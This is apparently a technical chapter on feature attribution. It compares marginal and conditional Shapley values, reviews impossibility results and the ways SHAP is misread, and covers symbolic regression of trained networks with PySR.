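- Marginal average: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The inputs in R take their values from a random row of the data, whatever the known values are, and v(S) is the average output over such rows.
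- Conditional average: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. This average covers only rows whose known inputs match those of the case.

If the only known input is that a person is 80, the marginal average combines that age with the jobs and incomes of people of all ages, while the conditional average combines it with the jobs and incomes of other 80-year-olds.

The attributions for f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) at (0.5, 1) show how much the choice matters:

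| Absent inputs come from | Output with nothing known | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| the reference (0, 0) | 1 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| the reference (0, 1) | 2.72 | 4.67 | 0 |
| data with x and y independent and uniform from −1 to 1 | 1.85 | 3.04 | 2.50 |

When the reference is (0, 1), y is the same in the case and the reference, so x accounts for the whole difference. The last row holds for both the marginal and the conditional average because x carries no information about y in these data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree only when the inputs are independent.

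Suppose a model computes f = x₁ and does not use a second input, x₂, which is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. Both inputs have a mean of 0, and both equal 2 in the case we want to explain.

| Known inputs | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2 | 2 |

The rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. The marginal average then draws x₁ from all the data, while the conditional average uses only rows with x₂ = 2, where x₁ is also 2. The marginal rule gives attributions of (2, 0), and the conditional rule gives (1, 1). If the inputs are normally distributed with equal variances and a correlation of ρ, instead of being exact copies, the conditional attributions are 2 − ρ and ρ.

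### The argument for marginal values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but assumed that the inputs were independent, which let them compute the marginal average instead, a much easier calculation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) reports that other researchers then defended this approximation as the better definition.

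Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for using the marginal average, with a binary version of the copied-input example. They treat a model as a device whose inputs cause its output, and distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the device. Entering a different number for x₁ does not change the number entered for x₂, even if the two real quantities are strongly correlated. The expected output after such an intervention equals the marginal average, so the argument needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world.

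Janzing and colleagues also compared both rules on linear models and found smaller errors for the marginal values. But they measured error against the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which is what the marginal rule gives for a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional values depart from that formula, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional values can be nonzero for inputs the model never uses. An auditor could conclude from such a value that a lending model uses an applicant's sex when it does not. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used three of ten inputs, but the conditional rule gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

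Conditional attributions can have the opposite sign to an input's effect in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = 100x + y with three equally common combinations of (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, but at x = 1 the conditional attribution of y is about −7.9 when y is 1 and +16.1 when y is 0. This is because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected output.

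### The argument for conditional values

Marginal averaging runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a table with columns x₁, x₂ and their product. Replacing only the product creates rows in which the third column no longer equals x₁x₂. The model was not trained on such rows, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the attributions.

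Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 inputs each. In 99 per cent of the points, every input was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should have given those five inputs the largest attributions. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at very low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixes values from different rows, which breaks the agreement between inputs and so creates new outliers.

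Marginal values can also differ between models that give identical outputs on real data. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, consider a table that records one quantity in two units, so that x₁ is always 2x₂. The models 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ then always give the same output. At (2, 1), with both means at zero, the marginal attributions are (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second. The conditional rule gives 10.5 to each input in both models.

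Such differences make it possible to hide a model's dependence on an input. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalising any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, but the overall marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

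This experiment supports each side on a different question. An attribution of zero is misleading to an auditor who wants to know whether predictions vary with sex, but it correctly shows that the network does not respond to the sex column itself. The conditional values cannot separate direct use of that column from the use of correlated columns.

Conditional values also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input changes the attributions of the others. In the running example with uniform data, adding a copy of y raises the attribution of x from 3.04 to 3.34 and lowers the total for y, now shared by two columns, from 2.50 to 2.20. The function and the information in the table do not change. Under the marginal rule, a copy that the function does not use receives zero, and the other attributions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues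 call the choice between the two rules a catch-22.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they illustrate each side with a linear model. The first model predicted defaults on loans from the company LendingClub. For each applicant, they reset up to ten inputs to their means, in order of attribution. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ranking. This was almost certain, because a marginal attribution in a linear model equals the change in output from resetting that input to its mean. The same property makes marginal values suitable for an applicant who wants to know how the lender's formula works.

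For the second example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because those values also credited genes the lasso had dropped.

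An elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs, gave about the same benefit with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while the preparation for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about the data and can choose the model may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed a real quantity. The intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe changes only a number entered into a program. A causal value function describes a change in the world, with its consequences for the other inputs:

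v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here "do" means setting the known quantities by intervention and letting the absent ones respond. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists this among the three common ways to fill in absent inputs, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a method of this kind. In the copied-input example, the attributions depend on which input causes the other. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the attributions are (2, 0). If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 2 also sets x₁ to 2, and the attributions are (1, 1).

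Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional average but count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so they violate the symmetry axiom. They give (2, 0) if x₁ is the cause and (0, 2) if x₂ is, so an input that the model never uses can receive the full attribution. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation. Both causal methods are only as reliable as the analyst's assumptions about the causes.

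### Choosing a reference

For a single-reference or marginal attribution, the analyst should start from the comparison the reader has in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may want to know only about things they can change. Setting the reference's age equal to the applicant's gives age an attribution of zero and divides the difference in model output among the other inputs.

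Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average of the data and random training rows as common references, along with special ones such as a blurred image. Zero is convenient in software but may be meaningless, as with a blood pressure of zero. The average can also be unrealistic, as with 1.8 children. In images, absent pixels are usually replaced with black. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. The attributions for a photograph of a dog would then partly reflect that error.

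If no single reference is natural, the analyst can use many. Because Shapley values are linear, marginal attributions equal the average of the single-reference attributions over all the rows. The analyst can therefore average over only a relevant group, such as approved applicants of about the same age. This makes the question more precise and avoids some unrealistic combinations of inputs.

### Estimating conditional averages

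Averaging the outputs of the rows that match a case gives an estimate of the conditional average, but this fails when the inputs are continuous, because the only matching row may be the case itself. Zhao and colleagues give an example with f = 10x₂ and independent inputs, where one of 100 rows is an outlier at (5, 1). No other row has x₁ = 5, so knowing x₁ seems to determine the output. The method therefore gives x₁ an attribution of about 5, although the correct value is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when every value in a case is unique, all the inputs receive equal attributions.

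Practical estimators therefore have to generalise from similar rows. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, divide them into two families. The first draws realistic values for the absent inputs and averages the model's outputs. These values can come from rows close to the case being explained, from a fitted distribution such as the multivariate normal, or from a generative neural network. The second fits a regression that predicts the model's output from the known inputs alone, which works because a conditional average is the best prediction under squared error. The analyst can fit a separate regression for every coalition or train one surrogate on many patterns of absent inputs.

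Researchers can compare these estimators without knowing the true conditional averages by measuring the mean squared difference between the model's full prediction and each estimate of v(S). Even a perfect estimate leaves some difference, because the known inputs do not fully determine the output. On a survey of drug use, Frye and colleagues could compute this minimum difference, which was 0.0436. Their surrogate scored 0.0441, their generative network 0.0536 and the marginal average 0.0634. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative network, but each new model requires a new surrogate.

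Olsen and Christensen tested separate regressions with TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data. This avoids training hundreds or thousands of regressions. The table shows the same kind of error for three of their five datasets, with the best TabPFN result for each.

| Data and model explained | Assuming independence | Best result without TabPFN | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 8 inputs, smooth model | 9.144 | 1.180 (generative network, 12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
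| Diabetes, 10 inputs, linear model | 0.196 | 0.126 (linear regression, 2 seconds) | 0.125 (about 13 minutes) |
| Wine, 11 inputs, random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forests, 9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |

The abalone measurements are highly correlated, and assuming they were independent gave very poor results. On the wine data, TabPFN had only slightly lower error than the independence assumption, while random forests halved the error. Olsen and Christensen therefore recommend using a regression similar in kind to the model being explained. Computing time also rises steeply with the number of inputs. For census data with 14 inputs, TabPFN took up to three days to explain 162 predictions, and a tree-based method with slightly lower error took 35 days. These times are only roughly comparable because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the other methods on CPUs.

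According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package mainly gives marginal values, while shapr gives conditional ones. The *shapr* (2025) paper describes a wide range of estimators and advises against the independence assumption. TreeSHAP has a "path-dependent" setting, which uses the training rows that reached each leaf to approximate conditional averages. But Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal values, so it is not a reliable way to estimate conditional ones.

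Repeating the sampling does not reveal errors in the estimated distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) derives confidence intervals for an input's overall importance, measured by its contribution to the variance of the predictions. With independent inputs, intervals meant to cover the true value 95 per cent of the time did so in 91 to 96 per cent of simulations. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73 and 68 per cent, and a larger sample did not correct this. Assuming the wrong form of dependence between two inputs lowered coverage for them to 80 and 88 per cent.

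### Grouping and decorrelating inputs

When the correlation reaches about 0.9, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated inputs, or estimating the uncertainty with a bootstrap. Grouping also works for single predictions, where the analyst treats the group as one player whose members are always known or unknown together. In the copied-input example, the pair receives 2 under both rules. If the groups are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional values agree for every model, and no unrealistic combinations arise. Grouping also leaves fewer coalitions to evaluate. However, the attribution no longer distinguishes between the members of a group, such as BMI and waist circumference.

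Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors, which also makes the two rules agree. A simple way to do this for two correlated inputs is to keep one and replace the other with its residual, the part that the first does not predict. The attributions depend on which input the analyst keeps. Suppose again that f = x₁ and both inputs equal 2, but that they are normally distributed with mean 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. If the analyst keeps x₁, it receives an attribution of 2. If the analyst keeps x₂, the model becomes 0.8x₂ plus the residual of x₁, so x₂ receives 1.6 and the residual receives 0.4.

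## What Shapley attributions cannot settle

An exact attribution with a well-chosen value function correctly divides the difference between two outputs, but it does not describe how the function behaves near the case being explained. For f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) at (0.5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, x receives 3.19, yet any small change in x would lower the output because sin(πx) peaks at x = 0.5. With (0, 1) as the reference, y receives zero, yet moving y from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output from 7.39 to 9.12.

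### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete (another name for satisfying the efficiency axiom) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so do Shapley values with a single reference or a marginal average.

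Suppose an analyst sees only the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output varies with one input near the case, for example that it rises or that it falls. Let the sensitivity of the analyst's decision rule be its lowest chance of being right over all models that fit one description, and its specificity the same for the other description. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

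A coin flip already reaches 1, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee anything better. The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously in a neighbourhood around the case, and that some of the baseline's values lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

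A model with one input is enough to see why. Let x be uniform from −1 to 1 and let the case be x = 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(0) minus the average of f. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both output 0 at the case and average 0, so both attributions are zero. Subtracting 16(x − 0.5) from each model wherever x exceeds 0.5 lowers its average to −1 and raises its attribution to 1, but near the case one model still rises and the other still falls. Other changes of this kind can produce any attribution. The construction also works with many inputs, because the model can ignore the rest and linearity then gives the same answer as before.

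Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when inputs are correlated, so the theorem does not formally cover them. But they too depend on the model's outputs far from the case being explained, so they do not obviously avoid the problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to three tasks. The simplest is telling whether the output responds to a small change in an input. The second is recourse, such as telling a loan applicant whether to raise or lower some quantity to improve the outcome. The third is detecting a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model should ignore. As a real example of the mistake they warn about, they cite work on cancer trials by Liu and colleagues (2021), who interpreted Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

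Networks trained on real data may behave better than those constructed to prove a worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded the network's actual response, and tried to predict that response from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, presumably because both the methods and the tests were local. On images, every method was near chance.

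Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model directly. In the running example, four evaluations are enough. Moving x to 0.4 or to 0.6 lowers the output to 7.04, while moving y to 0.9 gives 6.11 and moving it to 1.1 gives 9.12. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, random evaluations near the case can detect dependence on an input with any desired reliability. The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1 per cent effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. That is slow for one case but feasible, and testing one input at a time takes far fewer.

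### Irrelevant inputs with large attributions

Attributions can also mislead people about which inputs determined a prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, imagine a small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. Its model uses honours status, household type (urban or not) and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts 7 for urban arts students, 4 for non-urban arts students and 0 for those in humanities or sciences.

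Consider an urban honours student of science, for whom the prediction is 1. Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, and changing the other two inputs cannot alter it. With all twelve combinations of inputs equally likely, the average outputs are:

| Known inputs | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 17/12 |
| honours | 1 |
| household | 5/3 |
| field | 1/2 |
| household and field | 1/2 |
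| honours and any others | 1 |

Honours status comes first in two of the six orders and contributes −5/12 each time. It contributes −2/3 in the one order where only the household is already known, and +1/2 in each of the three orders where the field of study is already known. These contributions add up to zero. The household receives 1/12 and the field of study −1/2, so honours status, the only input that matters for this student, has the smallest attribution in absolute value.

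The result also depends on predictions for quite different students. If the model predicted 3 and 2 for the two groups of arts students without honours, instead of 7 and 4, honours status would receive 0.28 and rank first, even though nothing about honours students would have changed. Using a single reference student does not necessarily help either. If the reference is an urban arts student without honours, honours status receives −2.5 and the field −3.5.

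Marques-Silva and Huang use a logical definition of relevance, under which an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other inputs are. They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no inputs. More than 99 per cent of these functions had at least one of the problems on their list, but none showed the complete reversal of the college example, where the relevant input gets a Shapley value of zero and every irrelevant input gets a nonzero one.

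One could object that the example treats a few arbitrary classes as numbers. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore includes a regression model with two binary inputs. It outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1, and otherwise outputs 1 − 6α or 1 + 2α, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first gets a Shapley value of zero, although it alone determines the output, and the second gets α, which can be arbitrarily large. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a similar failure in a continuous function, so the problem does not depend on abrupt jumps.

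The 2025 paper blames the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. Its corrected scores use

v(S) = 1 if the values of the inputs in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

For a numerical output, the guarantee holds within a chosen tolerance. The honours student's status then receives 1 and the other inputs receive 0. An irrelevant input always receives 0, because adding it to a coalition never creates a guarantee. The researchers who found the counterexamples also make this defence of Shapley values, and it supports a narrower conclusion than their harshest statements about SHAP. Average-based attributions show how the expected output changes as information arrives, and learning that a student studies science does lower the expected number of activities. It is a mistake to treat that change as an account of what the prediction depended on.

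Corrected scores do not give the direction or size of an effect. For f at (0.5, 1), with a small tolerance, neither input alone guarantees the output, so each receives 0.5, and the rise of 6.39 does not appear in the scores. Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is also very hard for a large network, so nuSHAP, a tool that implements the scores, checks only a sample. It counts a coalition as sufficient if no sampled row with matching values has a different prediction. When few rows match, an insufficient coalition can pass because the sample contains no counterexample.

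Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on the same samples, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. When SHAP's inputs were ranked by the size of their attributions, average agreement was 0.84 on the iris data, which have four inputs, but 0.31 on census data, 0.08 on a table with 85 inputs and 0 on images of digits. The two definitions therefore usually give different answers. Létoffé and colleagues take this as evidence that SHAP's rankings mislead in practice, but that conclusion depends on accepting logical relevance as the standard.

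### Interactions and the shape of the function

The zero for honours status conceals a strong interaction, and an interaction index can reveal it. The Shapley interaction index of inputs i and j is an average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the coalitions S that contain neither input, first within each size of coalition and then across sizes. The expression measures how much the effect of one input changes when the other becomes known. For honours status and field of study, it equals 11/12 when the household is unknown and 7/6 when it is known, so the index is 1.04. An analyst who saw this number beside the attribution of zero would not dismiss honours status.

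In the running example, the index for x and y is 2.95 on the original scale and zero on the logarithmic scale. Reporting the 2.95 separately is more informative than attributing 3.19 to each input, because it shows how much of the rise requires both changes.

This remedy is only partial. A table with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, too many for anyone to read. A pairwise index also obscures interactions among three or more inputs. If the output is the product xyz, with all three inputs at 1 and the reference at 0, the output stays at 0 until all three are known. Every pair nevertheless has an index of 0.5, the average of 0 when the third input is unknown and 1 when it is known.

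Interaction indices also provide little information about the form of the function. For example, f and g(x, y) = exp(2x + |y|) have the same outputs at (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1), namely 1, e, e and e². Their attributions and interaction indices for (0.5, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, are therefore identical. But at (1, 1), f falls to 2.72 while g rises to 20.1. Improving the calculation could not distinguish the two functions, because it evaluates them only at the first four points.

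Plotting x's attribution against its value for many cases recovers some of this information. For f, the points would form a band shaped like a sine curve, and its width would reflect the interaction with y. The analyst still has to recognise the curve and work out how it combines with y.

### Rankings after retraining

Analysts often average the absolute attributions over many cases to rank the inputs of a model. If two inputs are strongly correlated, training the model again with a different random seed can reverse their order. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, express this as a conflict between three properties of a ranking:

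- Faithful: if one input has a larger attribution than another in a model, the ranking for that model places it higher.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model in the class.
- Complete: the ranking decides the order of every pair, without ties.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with attributions adding up, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by it. (Caraker and colleagues also misreport the earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Shapley values can have both.)

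The main assumption is that for any two inputs in a correlated group, the model class contains one model that gives the first a larger attribution and another that gives the second a larger one. The proof is short. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other, say the first above the second. If the ranking is stable, it keeps this order for the model that gives the second input the larger attribution, so it is not faithful to that model.

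The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the important question is when the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when two inputs are statistically interchangeable, meaning that swapping them throughout the data leaves the joint distribution with the outcome unchanged. Swapping the inputs inside a model then produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged. If the training procedure also has no built-in preference between the inputs, each order should occur half the time. In their test on breast cancer data, the order of one such pair differed between models 48 per cent of the time.

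When one of two correlated inputs is clearly more informative, nearly all accurate models may rank it first, so correlation alone does not make the inputs interchangeable. Still, unstable rankings seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Changing the value function, even to one that gives conditional attributions, does not remove the instability for inputs with equal causal effects.

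How far the attributions diverge depends on the kind of model. A lasso may keep one input and drop its near-copy, while a large random forest tends to use the two equally. For boosted trees, a simplified theory predicts that the favoured input's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In simulations at that correlation, the trees used the favoured input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on their depth, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of the gap.

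The proposed remedy, called DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages their attributions. If Δ is the average difference in importance between two inputs and σ is its standard deviation from one model to the next, the number of models needed is

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

The constant is 1.645², which corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of getting the order wrong when the errors are normally distributed. If the standard deviation is twice the difference, eleven models are enough. For interchangeable inputs, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so they are best reported as tied. Caraker and colleagues identify such pairs by dividing the average difference by its standard error and treating the order as unsettled if the result is below 1.96.

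Averaging attributions across retrained models makes them more stable, but the result no longer ranks every input. The averaged attributions describe what the training procedure tends to produce. That suits a researcher who wants a finding that holds after retraining, but a refused loan applicant needs to know about the one model that made the decision, and the average may rank that model's inputs in the wrong order. People who control a model can also manipulate its attributions, as Frye and colleagues did when they hid a network's dependence on sex.

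### Attributions read as effects in the data

Many users of attributions care less about the model than about the people or markets it describes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, of which 91 per cent used SHAP. Of the 150, 42 per cent clearly drew conclusions about the data from the explanations, for example about what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. Another 15 per cent used wording that readers could interpret that way. About three-quarters of the papers with clear misuse appeared in leading journals.

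This work treated attributions as marginal effects, the change in the outcome that goes with a small increase in an input. The two can have opposite signs even in a linear model. In the blood pressure equation from the first section, each year of age adds 0.5, but a 40-year-old compared with a 50-year-old reference receives −5 for age, because the attribution multiplies the coefficient by the difference from the reference. The sign is negative only because this person is younger than the reference.

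Ragodos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 5,000 simulated loan applications, whose approval depended on a known linear score. They trained a neural network that predicted approval with 86 per cent accuracy, then used SHAP to explain its prediction for one successful applicant. SHAP gave the largest positive attribution to the number of recent late payments, although late payments reduce the chance of approval. The applicant had none, compared with an average of 12. Credit score had the largest true effect, but SHAP did not rank it first.

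Being married received a negative attribution although its true effect was slightly positive. Distance from the average cannot explain the negative sign, because a married applicant is above average on that input. The network had probably learned a weak effect with the wrong sign, or the attribution estimate was imprecise. Attributions therefore support conclusions about the data only if the model has learned the relationship, the explanation describes the model accurately, and the reader interprets the numbers correctly.

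In a larger test on 100 applicants, LIME recovered the signs, the ranking and the most important inputs better than SHAP, though neither did well. LIME fits a local regression, so its coefficients are closer in meaning to marginal effects. Dividing each Shapley value by the input's difference from its mean improved SHAP's results, and for the 40-year-old it turns −5 into the correct 0.5. In a nonlinear model, however, this gives an average slope between two points, which can differ from the slope at the case being explained. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also showed promise, but no adjustment removed the problem.

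An input can have a large attribution without any statistical association with the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference and a second records only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first, so the second reading receives a nonzero attribution whenever it differs from its average. Yet the second reading alone carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the many methods that give importance to suppressors. The attribution correctly shows that the model uses the second sensor, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that interference predicts the signal.

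Even a correct marginal effect would not establish a cause. Late payments may be correlated with refusals because both result from a loss of income, in which case preventing the late payments would not address the lost income. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses about the data, then testing them with methods designed for that purpose.

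## Fitting a formula to a trained network

In the earlier comparison, f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²) and g(x, y) = exp(2x + |y|) received the same attributions because they agree at all four points used in the calculation. A formula would distinguish them because it gives the output at every point. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula and has to find both its form and its coefficients.

### Formulas as trees

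A program can store a formula as a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and every other node is an operation on the branches below it. The running function becomes:

```
exp
└── +
    ├── sin
    │   └── ×
    │       ├── 3.14
    │       └── x
    └── ×
        ├── y
        └── y
```

The usual measure of complexity is the number of nodes, here nine. An analyst can also give some operations more weight. If the sine and the exponential count as three nodes each, the total is 13.

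Many smaller trees approximate the same function. The table gives the mean squared error of several of them, with the constants shown, when x and y are drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1.

| Candidate | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 1 | 1.96 |
| x + 1.85 | 3 | 1.26 |
| exp(sin(3.14x)) | 5 | 1.00 |
| sin(3.14x) + 1.85 | 6 | 0.81 |
| exp(x + y·y) | 6 | 0.89 |
| 1.46·exp(sin(3.14x)) | 7 | 0.51 |
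| exp(sin(3.14x) + y·y) | 9 | 0.00 |

A formula is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is more accurate without being more complex. Of these seven, only exp(x + y·y) is not on the front, because another six-node formula has a smaller error. But it contains the correct y² term, so a search that discarded it immediately could lose that useful term.

### How the search works

Trying every tree is impossible except for very short formulas. The longest formula in a common physics benchmark has 40 nodes, and even with the shape of its tree fixed, there are about 10³² ways to fill in the operations and variables (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026, *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*).

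Most programs therefore use an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly modifies the better ones. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes an open-source program of this kind, PySR. With the settings in that paper, PySR starts from 40 separate populations of 1,000 random three-node expressions and repeats these steps in each:

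1. Draw 12 expressions at random and select the one with the best score, or occasionally a runner-up.
2. Copy the winner and mutate the copy, for example by changing a constant, exchanging one operator for another, inserting a node or cutting off a branch. About once in a hundred times, take two winners instead and swap branches between them, which is called crossover.
3. Put the result in place of the oldest expression in the population. Removing the oldest expression, and not the worst, makes it harder for one early success to take over.

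Crossover can combine two partial answers. The seven-node candidate in the table can be written as exp(sin(3.14x) + 0.38). Replacing the 0.38 in this form with the branch y·y from another expression, such as x + y·y, gives the correct formula.

An expression with the correct structure can still have a high error if its constants are wrong. The expression exp(sin(2x) + y·y) has the same nine-node structure as the answer, but its mean squared error is 0.58, higher than the seven-node candidate's. Random changes to the 2 might take a long time to reach 3.14. PySR therefore runs a standard numerical optimiser on the constants of every expression after each round of mutations. Cranmer reports that this greatly improves the discovery of formulas with unknown constants.

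PySR also simplifies expressions algebraically between rounds, but not after every mutation, because the search can reach some useful formulas only through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

To stop expressions from growing without limit, many programs add a fixed penalty per node to the error. PySR instead penalises whichever sizes are already common in the population, so the search keeps exploring both short and long formulas. Its populations exchange some members between rounds, and PySR keeps a permanent list of the most accurate expression found at each complexity, from which it takes the Pareto front.

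### Choosing from the front

A common rule selects the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity:

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (new complexity − previous complexity)

Here "previous" means the next simpler formula on the front. Suppose the data for the running function contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which adds 0.01 to every error in the table. The error then falls from 0.52 at seven nodes to 0.01 at nine, so the nine-node formula scores 1.98, while no simpler formula scores above 0.45. Larger formulas can only fit the noise, so their scores should be close to zero.

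The rule works well when the error falls sharply and then levels off. On real data the decline is often gradual, and the choice depends on the purpose of the formula. Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025), in *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, sometimes passed over their most accurate formula because a simpler one was easier to interpret. One of their results gives the energy of two missing atoms in molybdenum disulphide at a distance x:

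E = 4.895 + (cos(0.5)·cos(8 − 2x) − 1)·x²·e⁻ˣ

The decaying oscillation resembles known interactions between impurities in metals, which gives physicists a hypothesis to test. But cos(0.5) is just a constant, about 0.88, so not every symbol in the formula necessarily has a physical meaning.

### Fitting the data or fitting the network

Symbolic regression can fit either the recorded outcomes or the outputs of a trained network. Fitting the network's outputs is called distillation. The resulting formula is a surrogate for the network, so the first test is its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches those outputs.

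Distilling a network into a formula has practical advantages over fitting the formula directly to the data. A well-trained network averages out much of the noise in its training data, so the search has a smoother target. The analyst can query the network at as many points as needed, including combinations of inputs that are rare in the data. A network with smooth units also provides derivatives, which can reveal how a function splits into simpler parts. Most importantly, the analyst can fit a formula to each inner component separately, and a component with three inputs is much easier to describe than a whole model with a hundred.

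The cost, as with any faithful surrogate, is that the formula reproduces the network's errors. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, demonstrated this with the arithmetic of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They asked it to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers and fitted a formula to its answers. The scoring rule selected

x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)))

The extra term is usually tiny compared with x₀, so the formula describes a model that multiplies almost correctly. The correct product was also on the Pareto front, but the rule selected the version that fitted some of the model's mistakes. The sine term may not correspond to any step inside the model, since the search fitted only the model's outputs.

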